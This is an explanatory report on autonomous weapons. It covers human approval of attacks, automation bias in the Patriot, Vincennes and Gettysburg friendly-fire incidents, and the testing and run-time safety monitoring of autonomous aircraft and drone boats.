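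### The case for approval

A person may understand something about the situation that the software does not. The F-15E crew recognised a church because they knew what churches look like, and they understood why it mattered. But they needed a picture to do this, and a pilot who approves an attack on a distant aircraft may not have one. Approval is therefore most valuable when the operator has a separate source of information, such as a camera view, a flight plan or a call to another unit.

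Responsibility is a second reason to keep it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made while leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team reported movement. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

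Someone can answer for an attack in this way only if they really made the decision. Blaming an operator who had three seconds and no information except the software's suggestion would be unfair, and it could protect the people who designed the system or set the pace. In that case, responsibility might belong with the commander who chose to use the weapon. The directive already calls for appropriate care from those who authorise or direct such weapons.

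Requiring human approval can also slow down a crisis. Scharre compares fast autonomous weapons with the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% in minutes. Automated trading made the fall worse, though investigators still dispute what caused it. Exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody can impose a pause on two navies. If each side's weapons respond to the other's, a person who has to approve each step might ask what is happening before the next shot.

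This argument is weaker for purely defensive weapons. Shooting down a missile probably won't start a war, but losing a ship because nobody approved the shot in time might. The argument also fails if the people on both sides approve by reflex. It is strongest for a first attack on a crewed ship or aircraft, where the consequences are large and there is usually more time.

### Open water and crowded streets

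Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. He rejects them for close combat on the ground, where civilians move unpredictably and enemies hide among them. A child crouching by a road, for example, could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He argues that a soldier can infer intent from the surroundings, while software compares the image with patterns it has learned, and that more data will not remove this difference.

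His own mistake is awkward evidence for this, because he made it with excellent support and in exactly the conditions where he wants humans to decide. He admits that software that combined the reports and flagged contradictions might have helped. The case therefore supports using AI to advise the person who approves an attack. It doesn't show that software could never make such decisions well, and his confidence that the limit is permanent seems premature given how quickly AI has improved.

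The distinction is still useful, because an object in an empty sky has far fewer possible explanations than a person in a street. Scharre thought in 2016 that militaries could probably use autonomous weapons lawfully in limited cases, such as undersea, where there were no civilians. The CCA will work mostly in the air and the MUSV at sea, so both programmes seem to be among Ramos's easier cases. But airliners use the same sky as bombers, enemies will use decoys, and a CCA sent against ground targets will face some of the same confusion as a soldier.

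Location may matter more than the type of vehicle. A crewless ship in the middle of the Pacific might have no civilian traffic for many miles, so there would be little risk in letting a gun that fired only at fast incoming missiles do so unless a person stopped it. In the Strait of Hormuz, the same ship would have tankers, fishing boats and airliners around it. The Navy could require a person's approval to fire there and rely on a veto in open water, but someone would have to remember to change the setting as the ship approached the strait.

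## What happened when people supervised automatic weapons

In semi-automatic mode, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system needs an operator's approval for each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery.

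### Three Patriot incidents in 11 days

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles picked it up. Their screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

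The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). If they had waited, the software would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's flight path changed. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction, so the crew may have had more than a minute to question the classification.

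The British board of inquiry found faults on both sides. The battery's software defined anti-radiation missiles broadly enough to cover models worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado fit the definition. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers radio queries to show that an aircraft is friendly, had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler kind of query that might have worked. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely alone, not that the missile launched itself.

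The American investigation blamed the Tornado's IFF and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that an IFF reply would have prevented the shot. But IFF equipment sometimes fails, so a weapon that counts a missing reply as evidence of an enemy will eventually fire at a friendly aircraft.

Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, as Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported. The pilot was reacting to a cockpit warning and, the Air Force said, did not know the radar was American. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* described the battery as preparing to fire. Another pilot complained that Patriot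 crews "were locking us up on a regular basis", according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*.

The third incident, on 2 April, killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier from central Iraq. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the others more confident, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), and the command centre then ordered two missiles to be launched.

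*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account of that order. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's internal work on operators' vigilance after the shootdowns, says that commanders had put the launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost. They did this so that the batteries could stay in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, but someone would take a second look before making a launcher ready. When a missile track appeared, the officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but either didn't know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

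Hawley also says radar interference had created the track and no missile existed. The Patriot interceptor switched on its own seeker, searched for a missile and found White's jet. If this is right, checking the jet's identity might not have saved him, because the track the crew saw was not his jet. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which Hawley thought unfair. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

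The F/A-18 was therefore shot down by a system that would fire unless its supervisor vetoed the shot, and the supervisor did not realise this. The mode is less clear for the Tornado. According to the British account, the crew decided to launch, which suggests that the system needed their approval. But Hawley writes that batteries could "remain" in automatic mode afterwards, which suggests they had been using it before. In either mode, the Patriot crew had time to refuse the shot but saw no reason to.

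### Why the crews trusted the software

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending; eight engagements clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did. But the board criticised the system's largely automatic operation, in which crews learned to trust the software. That design suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq there were only nine missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights.

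With so many friendly aircraft, even very accurate software can be wrong in a large share of its alarms. The figures in the table are for software assumed to recognise all nine real missiles and occasionally mistake a friendly flight for one. The error rates are invented.

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False missiles in 41,000 flights | Share of missile alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
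| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

Nearly a third of the software's alarms would be wrong even if it correctly identified 9,999 out of 10,000 friendly flights. The actual record was not far off. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft. A crew told only how reliable the system was would have had no reason to expect so many mistakes.

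Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot works lower down, among ordinary aircraft. Hawley's early studies warned the Army that the automatic mode's rules were too "brittle" for that, meaning that they coped badly with unusual or ambiguous cases, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. Crews then used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army was very pleased with the system after the war, although there were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

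In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on automation in air defence. The Army nevertheless reduced its crews' training and experience. After the 2003 accidents, one of the Army's investigators told him that he had predicted everything in that paper. Hawley's later account may be biased because he had been right, but the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry, which had no such stake, reached similar conclusions about training.

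Hawley concludes that a poorly trained crew turns a supervised weapon into "a de facto fully automated system". The operators sit at the controls and have the authority to intervene, but they don't know enough to use it. Supervision isn't easy for well-trained people either. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army's review, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

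### The Vincennes and the altitude that nobody read correctly

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The airport also served Iranian military aircraft. About seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar, computers and weapons, recorded the airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The captain, Will Rogers, had warned the aircraft by radio and received no answer. He had only a few minutes to decide, and he approved the attack himself.

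The Navy's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. If the crew had read the altitude correctly, the captain would have had a strong reason to hold fire. The case shows that keeping a human in the loop does not necessarily make a weapon safe.

The immediate failure on the Vincennes was a human decision, but the display was accurate yet hard to read, which made the mistake easier. It gave altitude as a number, without an arrow or other sign that the aircraft was climbing, so a sailor had to compare successive readings during a gun battle. *Machine Failing* (2024), which argues that flaws in how the military buys and develops systems contribute to accidents, uses the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns as two of its four cases.

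### The Gettysburg and the cases since

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Yemen's Houthi movement had been launching drones and missiles at the ships that night, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. The first jet's crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

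Gettysburg is also an Aegis ship, but its crew had worse information than the Vincennes crew. The IFF system had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks, and the sailors on duty did not know it was not working. The Link 16 data network had been down for about three hours that evening. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had also reduced its radar coverage shortly before the shots so that its helicopter could land.

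The Navy's investigators still held the captain responsible. They called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent" given everything he could have known, and said action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary of the findings, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means that subordinates speak up, and keep speaking up, when they think a superior is wrong.

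A person decided to shoot, and the weapon did not fire on its own. Automation still contributed to the accident because the crew relied on machines to distinguish friends from enemies and did not notice when those machines stopped doing so. The Navy later found that the IFF problem with Aegis affected other ships too, which makes it hard to treat the accident as one captain's mistake.

The Gettysburg incident also shows how little time there can be to stop an attack. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute. Someone in one of the jets radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The carrier group's watch officer did not order a ceasefire until almost five minutes after the first report. Even an order after two minutes would have been too late to prevent the second launch, though it could have prevented a third.

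The newest cases are harder to judge because the official findings are incomplete. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reports that in March 2026, US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, whose six crew members all survived. That wording suggests ground-based missiles, but Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired at them. If so, automation probably mattered little, unless the pilot was relying on faulty radar data.

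On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later, Slayton (2026) reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that Central Command had preliminarily blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The full investigation is still open, so it is too early to say whether the first error was human or came from a sensor.

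### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead people to act wrongly because a machine recommended it, as those who fired on the Tornado did. It can also lead them to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. On the Gettysburg, nobody looked for a fault in a system they assumed was working.

Hawley also worries about the opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Against a large missile attack, operators who distrust the automation and insist on controlling every step may be too slow to stop any missiles. Distrust can also spread beyond the operators. Trench Art quotes a history of the 2003 war which says that many allied pilots thought Patriot was more dangerous to them than any Iraqi air-defence missile. When a Patriot radar locked on to them, some dropped decoys and manoeuvred hard to escape. Their fear was understandable after the Tornado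 was lost, but an air defence isn't working well if its own side is dodging it or shooting at it.

The aim is calibrated trust, meaning that operators rely on a machine as much as its accuracy in the current situation deserves. The same Patriot software may deserve a lot of trust during a missile attack and much less when hundreds of friendly aircraft are flying home. The Vincennes isn't a clear case of too much or too little trust, because the crew misread the computer's data rather than rejecting it, and then believed their own mistake.

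In the largest experiment on this question, Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024) asked roughly 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after seeing advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

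This is good evidence that a little knowledge of AI can be worse than none, but weaker evidence about military crews, who have training and face real consequences. It suggests that a short introduction that teaches people what a new system can do, but not how it fails, could make automation bias worse. Patriot training before 2003 seems to have had roughly that effect.

The 2025 CAE study was much smaller but closer to the job of directing uncrewed wingmen. Its participants trusted the wingmen's confidence scores less when the scores were misleading, as calibrated trust requires, but they also identified fewer signals correctly. They had noticed that the advice was bad but had nothing better to use. Their trust also depended mostly on the first few scores, which is worrying for a system that works well at the start of a deployment and then deteriorates, as the Gettysburg's IFF did.

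### Patriot crews and Aegis crews

The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Its own board later criticised the training for teaching "rote drills" instead of critical thinking. The British inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had completed all their training, but that the training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

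Army trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the software's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the courses were not much longer, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really good at this one. Crews in tests of new Patriot software still made the same kinds of mistake, especially when events did not follow the script.

Aegis gives its operators finer control than Patriot, whose automatic mode Hawley describes as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which a person can influence an engagement. An Aegis captain can set rules in advance for which tracks the system may engage, based on speed, height or direction, for example, and how much a person must do first. The system can then react automatically to a fast, low missile from one direction while requiring approval for everything else. This makes it easier to match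 the automation to the danger, but the captain has to understand the rules well enough to know what the system will do in an unexpected case.

The Navy also trains a ship's combat team together before it deploys, which in principle prepares it better for supervising automation than a Patriot crew, who can depend on people at another site whom they rarely meet. But the Gettysburg had lost much of this benefit. It was supposed to be running its carrier group's air defence, yet it had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident. An official from the group told investigators that he would have liked more than two days of joint sailing, so that they could try something, find that it did not work and try again.

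Aegis ships were responsible for the deadliest of these accidents and one of the most recent, so this comparison does not show that the Navy has solved the problem. There were also too few accidents, and their conditions differed too much, to work out which service's crews are safer per engagement.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Training has the best experimental support. In the French study of military aircrew, 45 minutes of practice with feedback roughly halved the error rate. Hawley recommends a similar approach, giving trainees hard cases until they learn when to trust the system. But the French study tested people the next day, so it doesn't show whether the improvement lasts for months or holds up in combat. The Navy has started 15 training initiatives since the Gettysburg accident, but it will take time to learn whether they work.

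Displaying uncertainty could have helped in most of these cases. A screen on the Gettysburg showing "IFF not working" would have told the crew that an aircraft's failure to reply was not evidence that it was hostile. On the Vincennes, a simple arrow could have shown that the airliner was climbing. For the Tornado, the display could have shown that the object fitted a very broad definition and had not answered one type of query. These claims are plausible but untested. The CAE experiment is a reason for caution, since an inaccurate confidence score can do harm. Telling a crew that a sensor has failed is probably safer than giving them a percentage, because it is easier to get right.

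Limits on automatic modes have a mixed record. The F/A-18 was lost while such a limit was in force, because the officer who gave the order did not understand how standby and automatic mode worked together. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Patriot units made no further launches in the war, but there were no more ballistic missiles either, so nobody found out whether they could stop one under this rule. Hawley thought there was often too little time to get approval, and that the rule had in effect taken Patriot out of the fight. A limit that applies only where friendly aircraft are flying would reduce protection less than a general ban.

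A second checker helps only if they have different information. Suppose two people each miss 20% of the machine's mistakes. If they miss them independently, both will miss only 4%. If they are looking at the same faulty track, the second may miss every mistake the first does, and the figure stays at 20%. In the F/A-18 case, two batteries and a command centre agreed and were all wrong. On the Gettysburg, many people could have objected, but the captain did not get the backup he needed. The British inquiry offers better support for providing different information, because it thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado.

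Better identification may do more than any of these. A working IFF reply from the Tornado would have prevented the shot, and the Navy believes a working IFF system would have identified the jets approaching the Truman. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that the military had never properly fixed the encrypted IFF after seeing it perform badly in many exercises. Some fixes are cheap. After the Tornado was lost, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warn the crew of every type of IFF failure. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the Gettysburg accident.

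### From batteries to aircraft that roam

A Patriot battery engages incoming threats from one place, and its crew have no other job. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) could fly from an area full of friendly aircraft into a mostly hostile one and return an hour later, and its supervisor may also be flying a fighter. That pilot would have to keep adjusting how much to trust a given sensor reading as the CCA moved, with less attention to spare than the Patriot crews had.

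Roaming aircraft can often look again from another angle, get data from another aircraft, or leave, so the case for an automatic mode is much weaker for them than for a battery under missile attack. But getting closer does not always make identification easier. A US official told CNN that near misses between friendly forces had been common in the Strait of Hormuz because aircraft defending ships have to fly close to enemy drones and missiles, "so it's hard to tell what's what". The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* quoted the remark before Central Command confirmed that friendly fire had downed the F-16. An uncrewed wingman in that airspace would have the same difficulty identifying what is around it.

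An air-defence crew could also shoot down a CCA wingman by mistake. A CCA returning without its link and with a faulty IFF system would look to the crew much as the Tornado did. It would be descending towards them without answering, and nobody aboard could radio them to hold fire. The Defense Science Board's suggestion of safe return corridors would help, provided the CCA can still navigate accurately enough to stay inside one. If the CCA is shot down, no aircrew are lost, but the crew on the ground will have made the same mistake and may repeat it with a crewed aircraft.

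## Testing autonomous systems and limiting their failures

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, General Atomics' CCA prototype, crashed shortly after taking off from a company airport in the California desert. The crash hurt nobody but destroyed the aircraft. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the jet's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and test flights resumed on 20 May, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*.

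### A wrong number in the autopilot

The centre of gravity is the point at which an aircraft balances. An autopilot uses the jet's weight and centre of gravity to calculate how far to move the control surfaces to raise the nose. If the centre of gravity is further back than the autopilot's figure, the nose rises more sharply than intended. If the jet is heavier than the autopilot's figure, it climbs less than intended, or sinks. General Atomics did not say which way its figures were wrong, but either error is most dangerous just after take-off, when the aircraft is slow and close to the ground.

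David Alexander, president of General Atomics' aircraft company, discussed the fault in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026). The company's standard autopilot had flown nearly 700,000 sorties, but on drones that don't manoeuvre hard. The CCA needed a new autopilot that could make a fighter's sharp turns without overstressing the airframe, and Alexander said the new one had made only about 43 flights. The old autopilot's excellent record was therefore weak evidence that the new one was reliable.

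A supervisor almost certainly could not have saved the jet. An aircraft 100 metres up and sinking at 20 metres a second hits the ground in five seconds. In that time the supervisor would have to notice the problem, understand it and send an order. The same autopilot would then carry out the order using the same wrong figures.

The Air Force's Colonel Timothy Helfrich said the response to the crash supported the decision to accept risk in testing "instead of operational risk". This is a reasonable argument for an uncrewed aircraft, because the fault led to the loss of one prototype and the Air Force found it before ordering production jets. But the corrected software had been flying for only four weeks when the Air Force placed that order in June. Alexander said the customer had asked them to "move quick" and they were doing so.

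### Testing flight software that learns

Engineers can read an ordinary autopilot's code to find a faulty calculation. This is much harder with machine learning, in which software learns to fly from data and practice. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify such software for flight-critical systems, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024).

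DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme was an attempt to test such software safely. It began in simulation, where a crash does no damage and software can practise the same fight thousands of times. In 2020 companies' AI pilots fought each other in a simulated contest. In December 2022 the developers loaded their software into a real jet for the first time, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

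That jet was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. The learned software sent its commands to a separate part of the flight controls, which Lockheed Martin's lead engineer called a "sandbox". Safety pilots on board could disconnect the software at any time. The jet also had "safety trips", code that limited how it could fly, helped it avoid collisions and restricted the use of weapons.

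The X-62A made 21 test flights for the programme between December 2022 and September 2023. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time, according to Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024). They often retrained the software overnight and flew it the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. This let them fix problems quickly, but it probably meant that few versions flew more than once or twice.

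In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The testers started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with the two jets flying nose to nose. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from a collision. A safety pilot can't do much in that time, so the gradual build-up and the automatic limits probably protected the crews more than the safety pilot's switch did.

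The safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights, and the programme reported no violations of the training rules. This is good evidence that learned software can fly a fighter safely under these conditions, though 21 flights are far too few to reveal rare faults. Brandon Tseng of Shield AI, one of the companies involved, said in 2024 that its AI pilot won 99.9% of its engagements. That figure doesn't measure safety, since a pilot can win nearly every fight and still break safety rules too often.

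DARPA also tried to measure how much pilots trusted the software. In flights organised by the University of Iowa, an AI produced control inputs for an L-29, a two-seat training jet, and a safety pilot carried them out. Sensors recorded the test pilots' physical responses and where they pointed their heads, according to *Automating Flight Control*. A pilot who keeps looking up from another task to check the aircraft presumably trusts the software less. DARPA considered another measure, taken from self-driving cars, which is the distance a vehicle travels before a person takes over.

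In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, a later DARPA-funded study, Smith and Schnell gave participants other combat tasks to do during air combat manoeuvres. Participants did these tasks better, reported more trust and had a lower workload with a system designed to calibrate their attention. The better performance is encouraging, but more trust is an improvement only if the software is reliable. A pilot can be relaxed about software that is about to fail, so none of these measures shows whether the software in the study is reliable.

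### What the X-62A has done since

The dogfights left out much of what makes air combat hard. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on training AI pilots, listed these omissions: real-world sensors, contested conditions, uncooperative opponents and any mission other than air-to-air combat. Tests of the X-62A in April 2026 addressed the lack of real-world sensors.

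In the X-62A tests, the AI used live data from an infrared sensor, which detects an aircraft by its heat. It completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). Lockheed Martin said the X-62A had tracked a T-38 training jet and flown itself into position to intercept it. This is an advance because sensor data contain errors and gaps that a simulated position does not. However, a training jet is a much easier target than an enemy aircraft that uses decoys.

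A parallel set of flights tested AI from an outside company and stronger safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. The Air Force plans to add a radar next. DARPA's follow-on programme, AIR, is meant to study combat between several aircraft when the software has incomplete information.

### How run-time assurance works

The X-62A's safety trips are a form of run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted program takes over when a complex one is about to break a safety limit. The advantage is that engineers only need to be sure that the simple program will take over in time and work correctly, even if they don't understand everything the complex one might do.

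The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It works in four steps:

1. The pilot flies normally while a monitor uses GPS and a stored map of the terrain to predict the aircraft's path.
2. The monitor repeatedly checks whether a standard recovery would still clear the ground.
3. Just before it becomes too late for that recovery, a simple controller takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up.
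4. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot gets control back.

A system that automatically pulls a jet out of a dive can't use one fixed trigger height, because a steeper dive takes more height to recover from. Suppose a jet is flying at 200 metres a second, needs 1.5 seconds to roll level and then pulls up along a curve with a radius of 1,000 metres. In a 30-degree dive, it loses 150 metres during the roll and about 130 during the pull-up, so the system has to act by 280 metres above the ground. In a 60-degree dive, it loses 260 and 500 metres, so the system has to act by 760. A rule such as "pull up at 500 metres" would interrupt the pilot in the shallower dive two seconds before necessary and act too late to save the pilot in the steeper one.

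Interrupting too often is a serious fault because pilots may turn off a system that annoys them. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's main fighter command, lists activating only when necessary as one of the design rules. Waiting until the last moment helps avoid unnecessary activations, but it leaves little room for errors in the map or the aircraft's estimated position.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots, while The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved. The totals probably differ because they cover different periods and types of aircraft.

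Someone has to judge whether a jet would otherwise have crashed, but some cases leave little doubt. Popular Science described two pilots who passed out from high g-forces over Nevada. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 in the other, and both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up. The laboratory says that 75% of F-16 fatalities come from flying a working aircraft into the ground and that the system can prevent 98% of those, which would be nearly three-quarters of all F-16 fatalities.

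### Sharing control instead of seizing it

Auto GCAS takes control completely, which can disrupt whatever the pilot is doing. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler method called Guardrails, which mixes the pilot's command with a safe one:

Command sent to the aircraft = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

Here λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the aircraft approaches a limit. To set it, the software predicts the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if it immediately began the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. When that margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control, but λ reaches 1 when no margin is left, and the backup then has full control.

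Suppose the pilot commands a roll towards a forbidden area at 40 degrees a second, while the backup command is to roll away at 20. When λ is 0.5, the aircraft still rolls towards the area, but at only 10 degrees a second. When λ reaches 0.8, it rolls away at 8 degrees a second.

The researchers tested Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024. Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot tried to break its limits on altitude, location and g-force. The aircraft stayed within the altitude and location limits but exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the software used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. The aircraft also bobbed when the pilot kept trying to fly below the minimum altitude.

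These are strong results for a first trial, particularly because the pilot was trying to defeat the system. But the mathematical guarantee holds only if the model of the aircraft is accurate enough. If a safety monitor used the same wrong weight as the YFQ-42A's autopilot, the monitor's predictions could also be wrong. A monitor therefore gives more protection if its figures come from a separate source.

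### Why a wrong target is harder to rule out

An altitude floor is easy to write as a limit:

Safety margin = current height − minimum height

The aircraft is safe as long as the margin is zero or more. An altimeter measures the aircraft's height, physics predicts how that height will change, and pulling up increases it.

The rule "do not attack the wrong target" has no safety margin that an instrument can measure, because whether a target is wrong depends partly on the law and on what the commander intended. Software can estimate some of this from radar and camera data, but the safety monitor then has to make the same difficult judgement as the system it is supposed to check.

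Prediction is also less useful for monitoring weapons. Auto GCAS can calculate that a jet will hit a hill in four seconds, but a weapons monitor can't calculate whether an unidentified aircraft will turn out to be an airliner. The backup action, holding fire, is easy to define but not always safe when a missile is approaching. If the monitor steps in after the weapon has fired, it can't bring the missile back.

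Designers can still limit where and when a weapon may fire, and what it may fire at. A CCA's software could block any shot outside a marked area, after a set time or at anything flying slower than a certain speed. These limits are well worth having because they reduce the number of things a weapon could hit by mistake. But a limit on location alone would probably not have saved Iran Air flight 655, which was near the fighting when the USS Vincennes shot it down.

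### Drone boats that stopped, sped up and collided

A Navy test in May 2025 shows how hard it is to choose a safe backup action. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that used Anduril's Lattice software when more than a dozen rejected their instructions and automatically idled. The drifting boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews were towing them in until 9 the next morning, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*.

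Stopping may be the safest response when a lone boat malfunctions in open water, but it can be dangerous when other vessels are nearby. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors who took part warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software's configuration.

On 23 June a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The Navy told DefenseScoop that the drone had received an "inadvertent command" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

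According to Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026), an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on the drone's autonomy mode. In that mode, the software had to keep the drone at least 80 metres from every other object, including the boat towing it. The tow rope was presumably much shorter than that, so the drone could not get far enough from the boat by pulling away.

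The captain had no way to take control of the drone. Another towboat pulled him out of the water, and he was not seriously injured. The operator's mistake started the accident, but a rule intended to prevent collisions made it worse, because nobody had allowed for the software being on during a tow. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode more clearly. These changes are sensible because they give protection even if an operator sends another mistaken message.

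Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a test off California the previous month. While officials were trying to fix its software, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from different companies, Saronic and BlackSea. The second boat's software failed at a seemingly basic task, either not detecting the stationary boat or not steering clear of it.

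A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both California accidents resulted from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside suppliers' autonomy software. CCAs could have similar problems, since their mission software is also supplied separately from the vehicle.

The Navy has continued to use the same type of BlackSea boat. In a 2026 exercise, boats running Lattice struck a retired amphibious assault ship, according to Sandboxx (2026). The strike is good evidence that the boats can complete a planned attack on a large target, but one success is little help in estimating how often they fail.

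### How many flights are enough

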